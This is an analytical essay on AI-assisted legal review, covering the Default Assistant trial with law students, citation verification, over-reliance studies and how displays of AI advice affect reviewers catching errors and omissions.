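1. The designers split the law into seven requirements, and each requirement into narrower questions. A case that fails one of the narrower questions fails the whole requirement.
2. Software converts the filings, many of them scans, into text and stores the text page by page.
3. For each question, the system retrieves the 4 or 10 pages that seem most relevant.
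4. A language model picks out the sentences and tables on those pages that bear on the question.
5. A program looks for each of these passages in the filings. It tolerates small differences, replaces the model's version with the wording in the file, and discards any passage it cannot find.
6. The model receives only the passages that survived. It then writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that cites them.

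The fifth step is a text search, so it catches invented quotations without relying on the model or on anyone's attention.

A model that reaches a conclusion before looking for a citation may cite a passage that merely sounds similar. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) introduced a method in which the model chooses the evidence before writing, and reported that the resulting shorter, more exact citations cut fact-checking time by almost half.

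*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena and Gaur, 2025) recommends a different order for most high-stakes uses, in which citations are added or checked after the text is written. In its comparison, citing afterward covered more of the statements, while citing during writing was more precise but slower. The paper recommends citing during writing for strict verification of claims. The Default Assistant does not quite do either, but debt cases are closer to strict verification. Poor coverage is also less dangerous here than in a chatbot. The system flags any requirement it lacks evidence for, so a missed passage will tend to cause a false alarm, which a person can clear up, rather than a wrongful judgment.

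The method suits short factual answers better than full rulings. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024), people found text more useful when it departed from its sources, but they took up to three times as long to verify it as text that stayed close to them. A statement such as "The last payment was on 4 December" can stay close to its source, but an explanation of why a worker had good cause to quit needs more than quotations, so the reader has more to check.

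### The screen for the last payment date

In these cases, a debt buyer must sue within four years of the last payment. The reviewer's screen divides this rule into questions, the first of which is whether the complaint gives a date for the last payment.

In the example that Worledge and colleagues reproduce, the screen shows the recommendation "Satisfied" and a one-sentence explanation that gives the date as 12/04/2022. Below that is the sentence from page 2 of the complaint where the debt buyer states the same date. The reviewer can quickly compare the two, or open the page, where the system highlights the passage if it can. The reviewer then chooses "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied".

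So far the reviewer has confirmed only that the company claims this date. The company must also prove the date with business records attached to a sworn declaration, and must have sued within four years of it. If the attached records show no payment after December 2019 and the company sued in January 2024, the claim is about a month too late, even though the quotation on the first screen is genuine.

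The Default Assistant deals with this by asking about the claim, the proof and the deadline separately. If a system wrote "the lawsuit is on time" and cited page 2, the quotation could be real without proving the conclusion. An agency that wants useful citations should therefore begin by making each finding narrow enough for one or two passages to settle.

### The trial with 66 law students

Worledge and colleagues tested the system with law students in a four-hour session. It began with 80 minutes of training, which a research attorney from the court helped design. The researchers randomly assigned students to work with or without the Default Assistant. Everyone used a website with the same list of requirements, links to the case files and a ten-minute countdown, but only the assisted group saw the recommendations and quotations. Each student reviewed 12 cases, and the comparison uses 204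 reviews from each group.

Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They were also 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement, or a minute and a half per file. They still needed a little over four minutes for the seven requirements, about as long as the court's attorneys are thought to spend on a whole file.

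The table gives the results for each requirement. The counts of defects come from working back from the published percentages.

| What the papers must show | Accuracy alone → assisted | Time saved | Defects caught alone → assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, with the lawsuit inside four years | 78% → 88% | 34% | 29 → 31 of 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% → 95% | 30% | 11 → 12 of 14 |
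| Debtor's last known address | 85% → 92% | 31% | 13 → 12 of 19 |
| Chain of title (every sale of the debt) | 88% → 93% | 18%, not significant | 3 → 3 of 6 |
| Contract or statement showing the debtor's agreement | 95% → 98% | 7%, not significant | No defects |
| Sworn declaration | 97% → 99% | 30% | No defects |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% → 91% | 24% | 11 → 17 of 18 |

The gains in accuracy are statistically significant only for the first three rows. For these questions, the reviewer has to search many pages for one fact, which is where a quotation should help most. Chain of title takes more reasoning, because the reviewer has to find the documents and then follow the debt from the bank through each later owner. Both groups missed half of the defects in this check, which is serious because a gap in the chain should prevent a judgment.

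For the debtor's address, accuracy rose by seven points only because the assisted students raised fewer false alarms. They caught one fewer defect.

### Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms

The same thing happened across the whole trial. In each group, the 204 reviews produced 1,428 answers, of which only 89 should have been "not satisfied". Someone who marked everything "satisfied" without opening a file would have scored 93.8%, about the same as the assisted students, but caught no defects. When defects are this rare, overall accuracy cannot distinguish a careful review from a symbolic one.

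Counting the two kinds of mistake separately is more informative. These figures also come from working back from the published results.

| | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Valid items wrongly rejected, out of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |
| All mistakes | 167 | 91 |

The assisted students made 76 fewer mistakes than the other group, including 68 fewer false alarms. They caught 84% of the defects, compared with 75%. Six of the eight extra catches involved the amount requested. Worledge and colleagues attribute that change to only one or two cases, which is hard to reconcile with their percentages unless several students reviewed the same defective files.

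Reducing false alarms is useful because each one delays a valid claim and makes the court review it again. But the Los Angeles court granted every case in the audit, including those it should have refused. The trial therefore mostly measured how much the assistant reduced false alarms, which the students raised often and the court seldom raises. The researchers recognize this and make the plausible but untested suggestion that the assistant might catch more additional defects in court than it did among students who were already inclined to reject.

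### When the assistant was wrong

On its own, the Default Assistant would have made about 106 mistakes on the same 1,428 questions, fewer than the unaided students made. It did better than the students on every requirement, and its accuracy barely changed when the researchers replaced defendants' names with names typical of different races and genders.

Worledge and colleagues report that assisted students caught most of the system's mistakes, but the quotations did not fully prevent over-reliance. When the system was wrong, students working alone answered a few more questions correctly on nearly every requirement than students who had seen its recommendation.

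If students caught more than half of the system's 106 mistakes, they corrected at least 54 and left at most 52. The assisted group still finished with 91 mistakes, so it must also have turned at least 39 correct recommendations into wrong answers. In the terms used for reviewers of drafts, the catch rate was above 50% and the wrongful-change rate was at least about 3%. Human review removed a net 15 mistakes, and the difference between the assisted students and the system alone is not statistically significant.

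The system was wrong about 7.4% of the time. At the students' rates, review would add more mistakes than it fixed if that figure fell below roughly 6%. The trial used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025 that is now well behind the best ones, so a newer model could plausibly have an error rate that low. A court would then have to lower its reviewers' wrongful-change rate before it could expect them to improve on the recommendations. This holds only if a false alarm counts as heavily as a judgment against someone who does not owe the money.

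### From the classroom to the court

Only 11 of the trial's 204 reviews involved a file with a flaw that should have prevented judgment. Unaided students rejected 8 of these and assisted students 9. Small changes in the sample can reverse a result. In the earlier version, which had 217 reviews per group, assisted students caught fewer errors in the written-off balance than unaided students did, but in the later version they caught more.

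Sixty-six students with 12 cases each could have produced 792 reviews, but the comparison uses 408, and Worledge and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Students also differ from the court's attorneys, who may have handled hundreds of these files. An experienced attorney might spot a bad recommendation sooner, or might have learned to trust the system after seeing it be right fifty times in a row, and a single session can't show which. The students also had ten minutes per case instead of four, which probably helped the unaided group more, because searching the file by hand takes longer. With only four minutes, the assistant might catch more of the defects that people working alone would miss, but people using it might also be more tempted to skip the quotations.

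Both groups used an explicit checklist, which is not the court's standard practice. Students without AI assistance caught about three-quarters of the defects in a set of cases that the court had granted in full. The checklist and the extra six minutes may therefore explain more of the difference between the court and the AI-assisted students than the AI does. The trial cannot separate these effects because nobody reviewed files without the checklist. A court could introduce a checklist without buying AI, and it would be sensible to measure the result before adding AI recommendations.

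The ten-minute limit also affected the scores. When time ran out, the website marked every unfinished item "satisfied". About 94% of items were satisfied, so this usually gave slow students correct answers they had not worked out, but any defect they had not reached counted as a miss. The unaided students were slower and probably ran out of time more often, which would inflate their accuracy and lower their catch rate. The researchers do not report how many answers the website filled in.

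No version of this trial could have revealed a mistake in the checklist, because the system, the students and the people who prepared the correct answers all used the same requirements. According to the Judicial Council of California, the law lets a debt buyer state either the date of the last payment or the date of default, when the cardholder first broke the agreement. The Default Assistant's requirement, as Worledge and colleagues describe it, mentions only the last payment. The court may have good reasons for its version, which its own staff helped to write. But if a valid complaint gave only the date of default, the system could flag it, a careful reviewer could agree, and both would be correct according to the answer key. In the same way, human review did not stop Michigan's averaging of wages.

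In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, Schwartz (2026), a California judge, thinks default judgments suit AI because so much of the review is structured, and wants every result linked to the record. Schwartz also warns that a tool used across a whole court will repeat a mistake far more consistently than one judge would. Someone other than the reviewers should therefore compare the checklist with the statute, and again whenever the law changes.

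Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court. Stanford University announced in August, in *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), that the team had funding for up to three years and was piloting and evaluating the assistant there. The team has not yet published results from the court.

### What a located quotation proves

When the program finds a quotation in the file, this shows only that the words are there. Current AI systems are good at quoting the file accurately but much worse at choosing quotations that prove everything they have written.

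Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how often genuine quotations support the medical claims they are attached to. They gave 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines and told them to support every claim with an exact quotation. Software checked whether the words appeared in the guideline, and a language model then judged whether they supported the claim. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotations to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share fully supported was about 76%, close to the best result. The quotations were seldom irrelevant. Those that fell short usually supported part of the claim but left out a detail, which might be a dose or an exception.

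When the researchers searched the same guideline sections again for better evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose from 37% to 85%. A court system could run a similar second search before a person sees the draft. These figures may not carry over to law, and the Default Assistant's narrow questions should leave fewer details unsupported than a paragraph of medical advice does.

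A second search for supporting evidence will not find evidence against a proposed finding. The Default Assistant reads 4 or 10 pages for each question, out of about 55. Worledge and colleagues rarely saw it miss a relevant page in the 20 cases they used for development. But if an account statement on page 48 contradicts the complaint and the system never retrieves it, the recommendation will look fully supported. The table lists ways a quotation can mislead even when it is found in the record.

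| Problem | Example | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation is irrelevant | The quoted payment was on another of the debtor's accounts | Compare the name and account number on the page |
| It supports only part of the finding | A contract shows that the bank sold a batch of debts, but not that this one was among them | Ask which passage supports each part of the finding |
| Another passage contradicts it | The complaint dates the last payment to 2022, but the bank's records show none after 2019 | Search the file for other dates and amounts |
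| Better evidence outweighs it | A manager's email promises the worker her old hours back, but six weeks of later pay slips show the reduced hours | Ask who wrote each document, when and why |
| The software misread a scan | A faint "2019" became "2017" in the converted text | Look at the image of the page |

The location check can miss the last problem because, on a scanned page, the program can search only the converted text. A quotation also cannot show that something is missing from the file, which requires checking the decision as a whole.

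Most of the remedies in the table require the reviewer to open the cited page, and people often don't. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated how much they trusted its answers. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random links, although random links raised trust less than relevant ones did. They checked the citations in fewer than one in ten of the answers that had them.

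Links to sources can still help people reject an AI's wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. When a wrong answer came without an explanation, 78% of people agreed with it if it had no sources, compared with 68% if it had them. But 189 of the 308 never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who chose to open sources may have differed from those who didn't, which could explain some of that gap.

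These participants were members of the public answering trivia, with nothing like a referee's training or responsibility. The Default Assistant also shows the quotation on the screen, so a reviewer can check the wording without a click but must still click to see the surrounding page. Worledge and colleagues do not report how often students opened that page. The court could log this during its own study and see whether reviewers who open the page catch more of the system's mistakes.

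Making the evidence easier to see can also backfire. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had AI systems highlight the facts in a question that their answers relied on. The highlights helped people under time pressure recognize correct answers, but tended to make them accept wrong ones. Explanations had a similar effect in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. When the AI was wrong, 32% of people got the question right if they saw only its answer and sources, compared with 23% when they also saw its reasons.

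## What to show the reviewer, and when to show the AI's answer

An AI system that drafts a ruling has usually selected passages from the file, written reasons and reached a conclusion. Some systems can also estimate how likely the conclusion is to be right. An agency can show the reviewer all of this, leave parts out, or hold the conclusion back until the reviewer has formed a view.

Researchers have tested most of these choices, but rarely on people who decide cases for a living. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and 20 of them used novices. Judges may behave differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence that judges use risk scores as a shortcut, and they cite research in which the influence of automated recommendations shrank over time. But a bare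 score is much easier to ignore than a finished draft. The experiments are probably a better guide to the direction of a display's effect than to its size.

### Sending people only the doubtful items

An agency could ask for a person's help only when the AI is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on a fact-checking task. The test used 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models, and careful human raters had already established which were accurate. An AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

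The researchers ran the checker 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. If 45 of 50 usable runs gave the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 90%. The measure worked fairly well, since the checker was right more often when its confidence was higher.

Overall, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among several people. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the people's answers for those 280 sentences and the checker's for the rest raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

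This kind of routing leaves a serious gap because people never see the errors the checker is confident about. The percentages imply that the checker got about 236 sentences wrong and was confident about roughly 125 of them, or more than half. In a benefits agency, these would be wrong rulings that nobody had looked at, and under the GDPR they would count as solely automated decisions.

An agency that has a person sign every ruling can still use the AI's confidence to schedule the work. It could run the AI more than once on each appeal, then allow 40 minutes for review if the answers differ and 20 if they match. A few runs might be enough to show whether the answer is stable, but runs that all misread the same faint scan will agree on the wrong result. The agency should probably keep the confidence figure off the referee's screen, because a referee who sees a high number is more likely to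 sign quickly.

### Evidence or a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested what to show the people who received the doubtful sentences. They used ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the checker's output, and one saw a case for and a case against the sentence's accuracy. The table gives the main results for the 280 sentences.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the checker was right | Accuracy when the checker was wrong |
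|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly worse than with no help |
| The same, plus confidence | 84% | Clearly worse than with no help |
| Verdict and confidence | Better than with no help | Clearly worse than with no help |
| Verdict alone | Better than with no help | No clear difference |
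| Search results alone | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Two opposing cases | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Search results with quotations helped people when the checker was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. This was the only display that clearly raised overall accuracy on the doubtful sentences, from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better when the checker was right, but lost the gain when it was wrong.

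The researchers next gave the search results and quotations to a larger group and combined that group's majority vote with the checker's confident verdicts. The combination was 91.3% accurate on all 1,918 sentences, higher than either the checker or people alone. But a referee usually works without a group, and with one person per sentence the same calculation gives about 90%.

The quotations helped less as people gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, individuals working without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. Search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and people were less accurate with a display that included the AI's verdict and confidence than with no help. A referee who has decided hundreds of appeals is probably more like these practiced raters than the beginners. If so, the experiments support withholding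 the verdict more strongly than they support expecting quotations to improve accuracy.

The raters were online workers, not adjudicators. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill in checking facts. The raters judged single sentences against the open web, whereas a referee works within a closed record and has to decide what many findings mean together.

Withholding the AI's answer also slows people down and does not always make them more accurate. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some people saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, while others could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people exploring the evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 seconds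 for those given a plain recommendation.

People who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence before deciding that the theme was there, and those who knew more about the subject were just as susceptible. People who explored the evidence kept roughly the same standard as people with no AI. If benefit fraud investigators reacted to recommendations the same way, they would accuse more innocent people and miss fewer guilty ones.

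### One answer or arguments for several

A system can set out the arguments for and against each possible answer instead of withholding its view. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a legal task. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content, and a report has to explain why the content is illegal. In the study, 450 people in Germany used a mock social media site. Each person saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to choose the provision of German law that an illegal post broke and give reasons.

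A third of the participants worked without AI. Another third saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

Everyone with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and incorrect help on the other. The researchers planted three types of error:

- A near miss was a closely related but wrong provision, such as the ban on inciting crimes in place of the ban on hate speech.
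- An overbroad error was a related provision that stretched the law too far.
- An out-of-scope error was a provision with no legal relevance to the post.

In the display with several provisions, the wrong one came with stronger supporting arguments than its competitors.

When the AI was wrong, 74% of people who saw arguments for several provisions chose the right one, compared with 46% of those who saw a single suggestion. The advantage was largest for near misses and much smaller for out-of-scope errors, which more people noticed under either display. Near misses are also the most worrying errors in a draft ruling, because a draft that applies a neighboring rule to the right facts can read very well.

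When the AI was right, 82.0% of people chose correctly with several arguments and 86.7% with a single suggestion. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers could not rule out a meaningful loss of accuracy. If the difference is real, showing several arguments leads to more correct answers overall only when the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. At a 10% error rate, about 81% of people would choose correctly with several arguments and 83% with one suggestion. An agency might still accept that loss if it most wants to catch the AI's wrongful refusals.

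When the help was correct, the extra arguments also raised the median decision time to 236 seconds, from 204 with a single suggestion. Two trained raters scored people's written reasons and found them no better. A referee who picks the right rule after seeing both sides could therefore still explain poorly why it applies.

These participants were members of the public, and the display was simpler than a real one would be. Many of the provisions other than the planted answer came with minimal or placeholder arguments. A referee who has to compare four fully argued outcomes might need much longer. The result is also hard to reconcile with the Google experiments, in which two opposing cases made no difference. Jain and colleagues suspect that their raters may have ignored them.

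A modest version for the warehouse worker's appeal would present competing arguments only on the disputed question of good cause. The screen could show the pay slips and her testimony on one side and the manager's account on the other, and leave the answer blank. It wouldn't need to present two sides on whether she filed the appeal in time if the date stamp settles it.

### Before or after the reviewer's own view

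Reviewers usually see the proposed outcome first and then decide whether to change it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that tested the opposite order with invented criminal cases. In the first, 150 people from Spain each read three cases with seven witness statements that pointed toward either guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI system then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

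One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. Both groups could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

| Share of people who were right | AI's rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, in the case where the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
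| Response to the AI's rating in the same case | 34.2% | 43.2% |
| Own judgment, in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |

The first row compares people who had not yet seen the wrong rating with people who had, so it is not strong support for asking people to judge first. An agency acts on the final decision, which for the group that judged first is in the second row. After this group saw the wrong rating, its accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%, and its remaining advantage over the other group was not statistically significant.

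Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the wrong rating. Judging by the published figures, another 67 must have chosen "medium", although the statements pointed clearly one way. They resisted the AI's answer but did not reach the right one, much as the Greek teachers stopped short of the fair mark.

In the second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI's rating was wrong in three of them. When the statements pointed to innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, compared with 28 for those who had already seen it. But after seeing the wrong ratings, only 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of the others got all three of these cases right. The large benefit of seeing correct advice first, shown in the last row of the table, did not reappear.

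Other research is more favorable to asking people for their own judgment first. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen on pretrial risk, in which people were most accurate when they gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people handled wrong advice better if they had decided first, though they still over-relied on it. Raees and Papangelis also list requiring this kind of effort among the few measures that improved reliance in the studies they reviewed. Displaying the AI's uncertainty had no effect, nor did several common kinds of explanation.

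Reviewers may not like having to wait for the AI's answer until they have done their own work. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people who score sleep recordings, accuracy improved most when scorers used the AI as a quality check after doing their own scoring. Many of them preferred to have it from the start, because they found that more efficient and felt more confident.

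If the software saves the referee's provisional decision before revealing the AI's draft, the agency can also check whether the referee changed it. When a referee first writes "good cause, because the hours halved" and then signs a refusal, the agency can ask for an explanation or send the file to a colleague. Agudo and colleagues similarly propose that a third person examine disagreements between the first decision-maker and the AI. The saved decision would also help show that the referee exercised their own judgment. The agency should ask referees for explanations both when they agree with the AI and when they disagree.

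The added time depends mainly on whether the reviewer already knows the case. A referee who has just held the hearing could record an answer and a sentence of reasons on each disputed issue in perhaps five minutes. Over 1,000 appeals, that would add about 83 hours to the 500 hours that 30-minute reviews would take. A reviewer who was not at the hearing would first have to read the file or listen to the recording, which could use up most of the time the AI saves.

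An agency could reduce the extra work by asking for a provisional decision only in some cases. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) uses a mathematical model, without data from real people, in which asking for independent work only on flagged cases does better than always asking for it. The model assumes that flagging takes no resources and happens before the person starts work. A flag based on low confidence would miss errors like the 125 about which Google's checker was confident, so it would be sensible to add a random selection of unflagged appeals. If the two groups together made up a fifth of the caseload, the extra work would fall to about 17 hours.

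The opposite approach is for the person and the AI to decide each case without seeing each other's answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulated a version in which their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. The simulation used data from ten earlier experiments, covering more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and the risk of rearrest.

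The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Most of the gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who were shown the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas a second person sided with the AI 71% of the time.

But when the AI was wrong, the independent procedure was almost 12 points less accurate than giving people advice. People and AI systems often get the same difficult cases wrong, so the first person might agree with the error, and the second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It is therefore a poor choice for an agency that mainly wants its reviewers to catch the AI's mistakes.

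The procedure also takes more staff time to reach decisions than working without AI, because a person has to decide every case unaided and between 22% and 49% of cases in the ten datasets needed a second person. An agency could still save time by having the AI draft the reasons afterward.

### Highlights or summaries

Reviewers also need help navigating a long file. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students at nine American law schools three legal complaints to read. The students answered factual questions about each complaint and judged whether the plaintiff should win. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither.

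The highlighting shaded each word by how much it had influenced the AI's summary. Students who had only the highlighting took an average of 941 seconds, about 30% less than the 1,338 seconds for students without AI. They answered the questions about as accurately and were just as likely to scroll to the end of the complaint. The highlighting did not detectably change their views on who should win.

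The one-sentence summaries saved no time. Students who had both forms of help gained less than those who had only the highlighting, although the evidence for that difference is weak. One sentence cannot answer detailed questions about a complaint, so these results provide little evidence about the longer case summaries that systems like the AI Arbitrator produce. A page-long summary might save more time but also give the reviewer more reason not to open the exhibits.

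The experiment cannot show whether either kind of help causes over-reliance, because the researchers used only complaints that the AI had summarised well. They chose from 100 complaints, and two lawyers had both judged the summary fit to publish for 58 of them. Nobody in the experiment saw highlighting that marked the wrong paragraph or missed the important one. A referee in a hurry could easily skip a pay slip that wasn't highlighted. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, highlighted facts made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

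The method of highlighting also matters. In an earlier test that Nielsen and colleagues describe, two specialist editors checked AI summaries in 83 seconds with this kind of shading and 148 seconds without it. Shading the words that also appeared in the summary did not make the editors faster. Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, supplied the tool for the student experiment and employed two of the four researchers, under an agreement that guaranteed academic freedom. The students took part in 2022, so newer models may well highlight text better. An agency should test them on files where the highlighting misses the decisive passage.

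### More detail or less

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues found that breaking an AI's advice into parts mostly made people agree with it more, rather than helping them find the weak part. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable. An AI system gave an overall answer that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw two partial answers, one based on the photographs and the other on details such as mileage and age.

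People who saw the partial answers followed the overall answer 74.7% of the time when it was right, compared with 69.8% for those who saw only the overall answer. When it was wrong, they rejected it 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the other group. They agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The change came entirely from cars on which the two partial answers agreed. For these cars, people rejected wrong advice 25.0% of the time when they saw the partial answers, down from 37.5% when they did not. Agreement was no sign of accuracy, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether the partial answers agreed or not. When the partial answers disagreed, showing them barely changed people's decisions.

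In an ordinary system, agreement between the two partial answers might carry some information, but much less than it appears to, because both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. In a draft ruling, the model might likewise write that the documents, the testimony and the earlier cases all support a refusal. A reviewer could take this for three separate confirmations, even though one model interpreted all three. The Default Assistant also divides its advice, but it attaches quotations that the reviewer can check against the file.

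Total accuracy can hide this problem. It was 61.8% among people who saw only the overall answer and 66.9% among those who saw the partial answers and explanations for each. But someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75%, so people could improve just by agreeing more often.

Researchers noticed a similar effect of explanations years earlier. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which Mishra and colleagues cite, explanations made people accept more of an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. In another experiment they cite, even explanations with no useful content increased trust. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors, because they concentrated on the model instead of the case. Those studies used older systems, and current models write far more fluent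 explanations.

Explanations did slightly better in the used-car experiment. They raised acceptance of right answers from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong answers fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could be due to chance. The explanations still did not help people tell good advice from bad. A benefits agency has to give the claimant reasons anyway, but the referee can look at the evidence before reading them. The software could open the cited exhibits first and show the drafted reasons after the referee has answered the disputed questions.

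### Comparing the choices

The last column shows how well the evidence applies to people who decide legal cases, which is a stricter test than whether the experiment was good.

| Choice | Effect on over-reliance | Cost | Strength of evidence for legal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send only low-confidence items to people | None on the AI's confident errors, which nobody reviews | Repeated AI runs, and unreviewed decisions may be unlawful | Weak: online workers checking facts |
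| Show evidence and withhold the verdict | Avoids the harm that fuller displays cause when the AI is wrong | About 20 extra seconds per item in a word puzzle; no ready-made draft | Weak: online workers, and the gain in accuracy faded with practice |
| Show arguments for several answers | Large reduction, especially for near misses | About half a minute per decision, and possibly fewer right answers when the AI is right | Moderate: a legal task, but members of the public |
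| Ask for a provisional decision first | Protects the first view, but gives the final decision little protection | A few minutes after a hearing, or a full reading of the file for a newcomer | Weak to moderate: laypeople and invented criminal cases |
| Keep the person and the AI independent, with a tiebreaker | Nobody sees the AI's advice before deciding, but more of its errors survive | An unaided decision in every case and a second person in 22–49% | Weak: simulations from mostly non-legal data |
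| Highlight the file | Unknown for poor highlighting of legal files | Saves about 30% of reading time | Moderate for speed, with law students; very weak for over-reliance |
| Add a one-sentence summary | Unknown | No time saved | Moderate for speed, with law students; none for over-reliance |
| Split the advice into parts | Increases it when the parts agree | More to read | Weak: used-car prices |
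| Add a fluent explanation | Often increases it | More to read | Moderate: many experiments, but few with legal professionals |

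## Checking the decision as a whole

A good display helps a referee judge the evidence on the screen, but the evidence that decides the case may be missing. A referee can therefore confirm that every quotation in a draft ruling is genuine and supports the sentence that cites it, and still sign the wrong decision.

In the warehouse worker's appeal, the AI might leave out an exhibit, such as an email in which her manager announced shorter hours. It might miss a precedent, such as a recent appellate ruling that a large cut in hours is good cause to quit. It might frame the issue wrongly and examine whether she chose to leave, when the legal question is why she left. Or it might weigh the findings badly and prefer the manager's recollection to payroll records from the time.

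Research on medical records shows that AI summaries can score well on accuracy but much worse on completeness. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a surgical team tried an AI assistant on 62 patients' charts. The summaries scored high for accuracy 84% of the time and for citing their sources 85% of the time, but 45% scored poorly for leaving out pertinent information.

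Some omissions are harmless. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invented detail. When six physicians wrote notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, they left out the same item 58% of the time, which suggests that many of the missing details were minor. A draft ruling also has to leave out most of the file, so the reviewer's job is to find the omissions that could change the outcome.

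Human judges leave things out too. beSpacific's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that Bridget McCormack, a former Michigan chief justice who now leads the American Arbitration Association, had to review complaints that lower-court judges had failed to consider key evidence or to rule on parts of a case.

### Can a reviewer find what a draft leaves out?

Williams objected to New York's policy, arguing that nothing in a draft shows that a case or fact is missing, so a reviewer can find the omission only by redoing the AI's work. If this is right, an agency's review cannot be both quick and good at catching omissions.

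Williams was writing about lawyers' court filings, and the argument is strongest for legal research. The body of law is open-ended, and a draft's list of cited cases does not show which other cases exist. Williams mentions a New York judge who considers it a major problem that AI-generated filings ignore controlling appellate rulings.

A referee with a closed record is in a better position because the documents can be counted. Williams makes a similar point about e-discovery, in which software picks out the relevant documents from a fixed collection. Because the collection is fixed, people can check a sample and estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. A benefits file is also fixed, so if the draft cites 5 of the file's 12 documents, the referee can read the other 7. This repeats some of the AI's work but still saves the referee most of the time that summarizing,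 legal research and drafting would take.

The approach works less well for large files. If one decisive email is among 200 uncited documents and the referee reads 20 of them at random, the chance of finding it is one in ten. An agency can use sampling to estimate how often its system omits something important, but sampling gives an individual claimant little protection.

Reviewers also catch some omissions without any special aid, because they know things that are not in the draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of factual errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, summarizing the same research, reports that physicians missed an average of two-thirds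 of the faulty drafts. Williams is therefore wrong that review cannot reveal omissions even in principle, but right that an agency should not count on review to find them.

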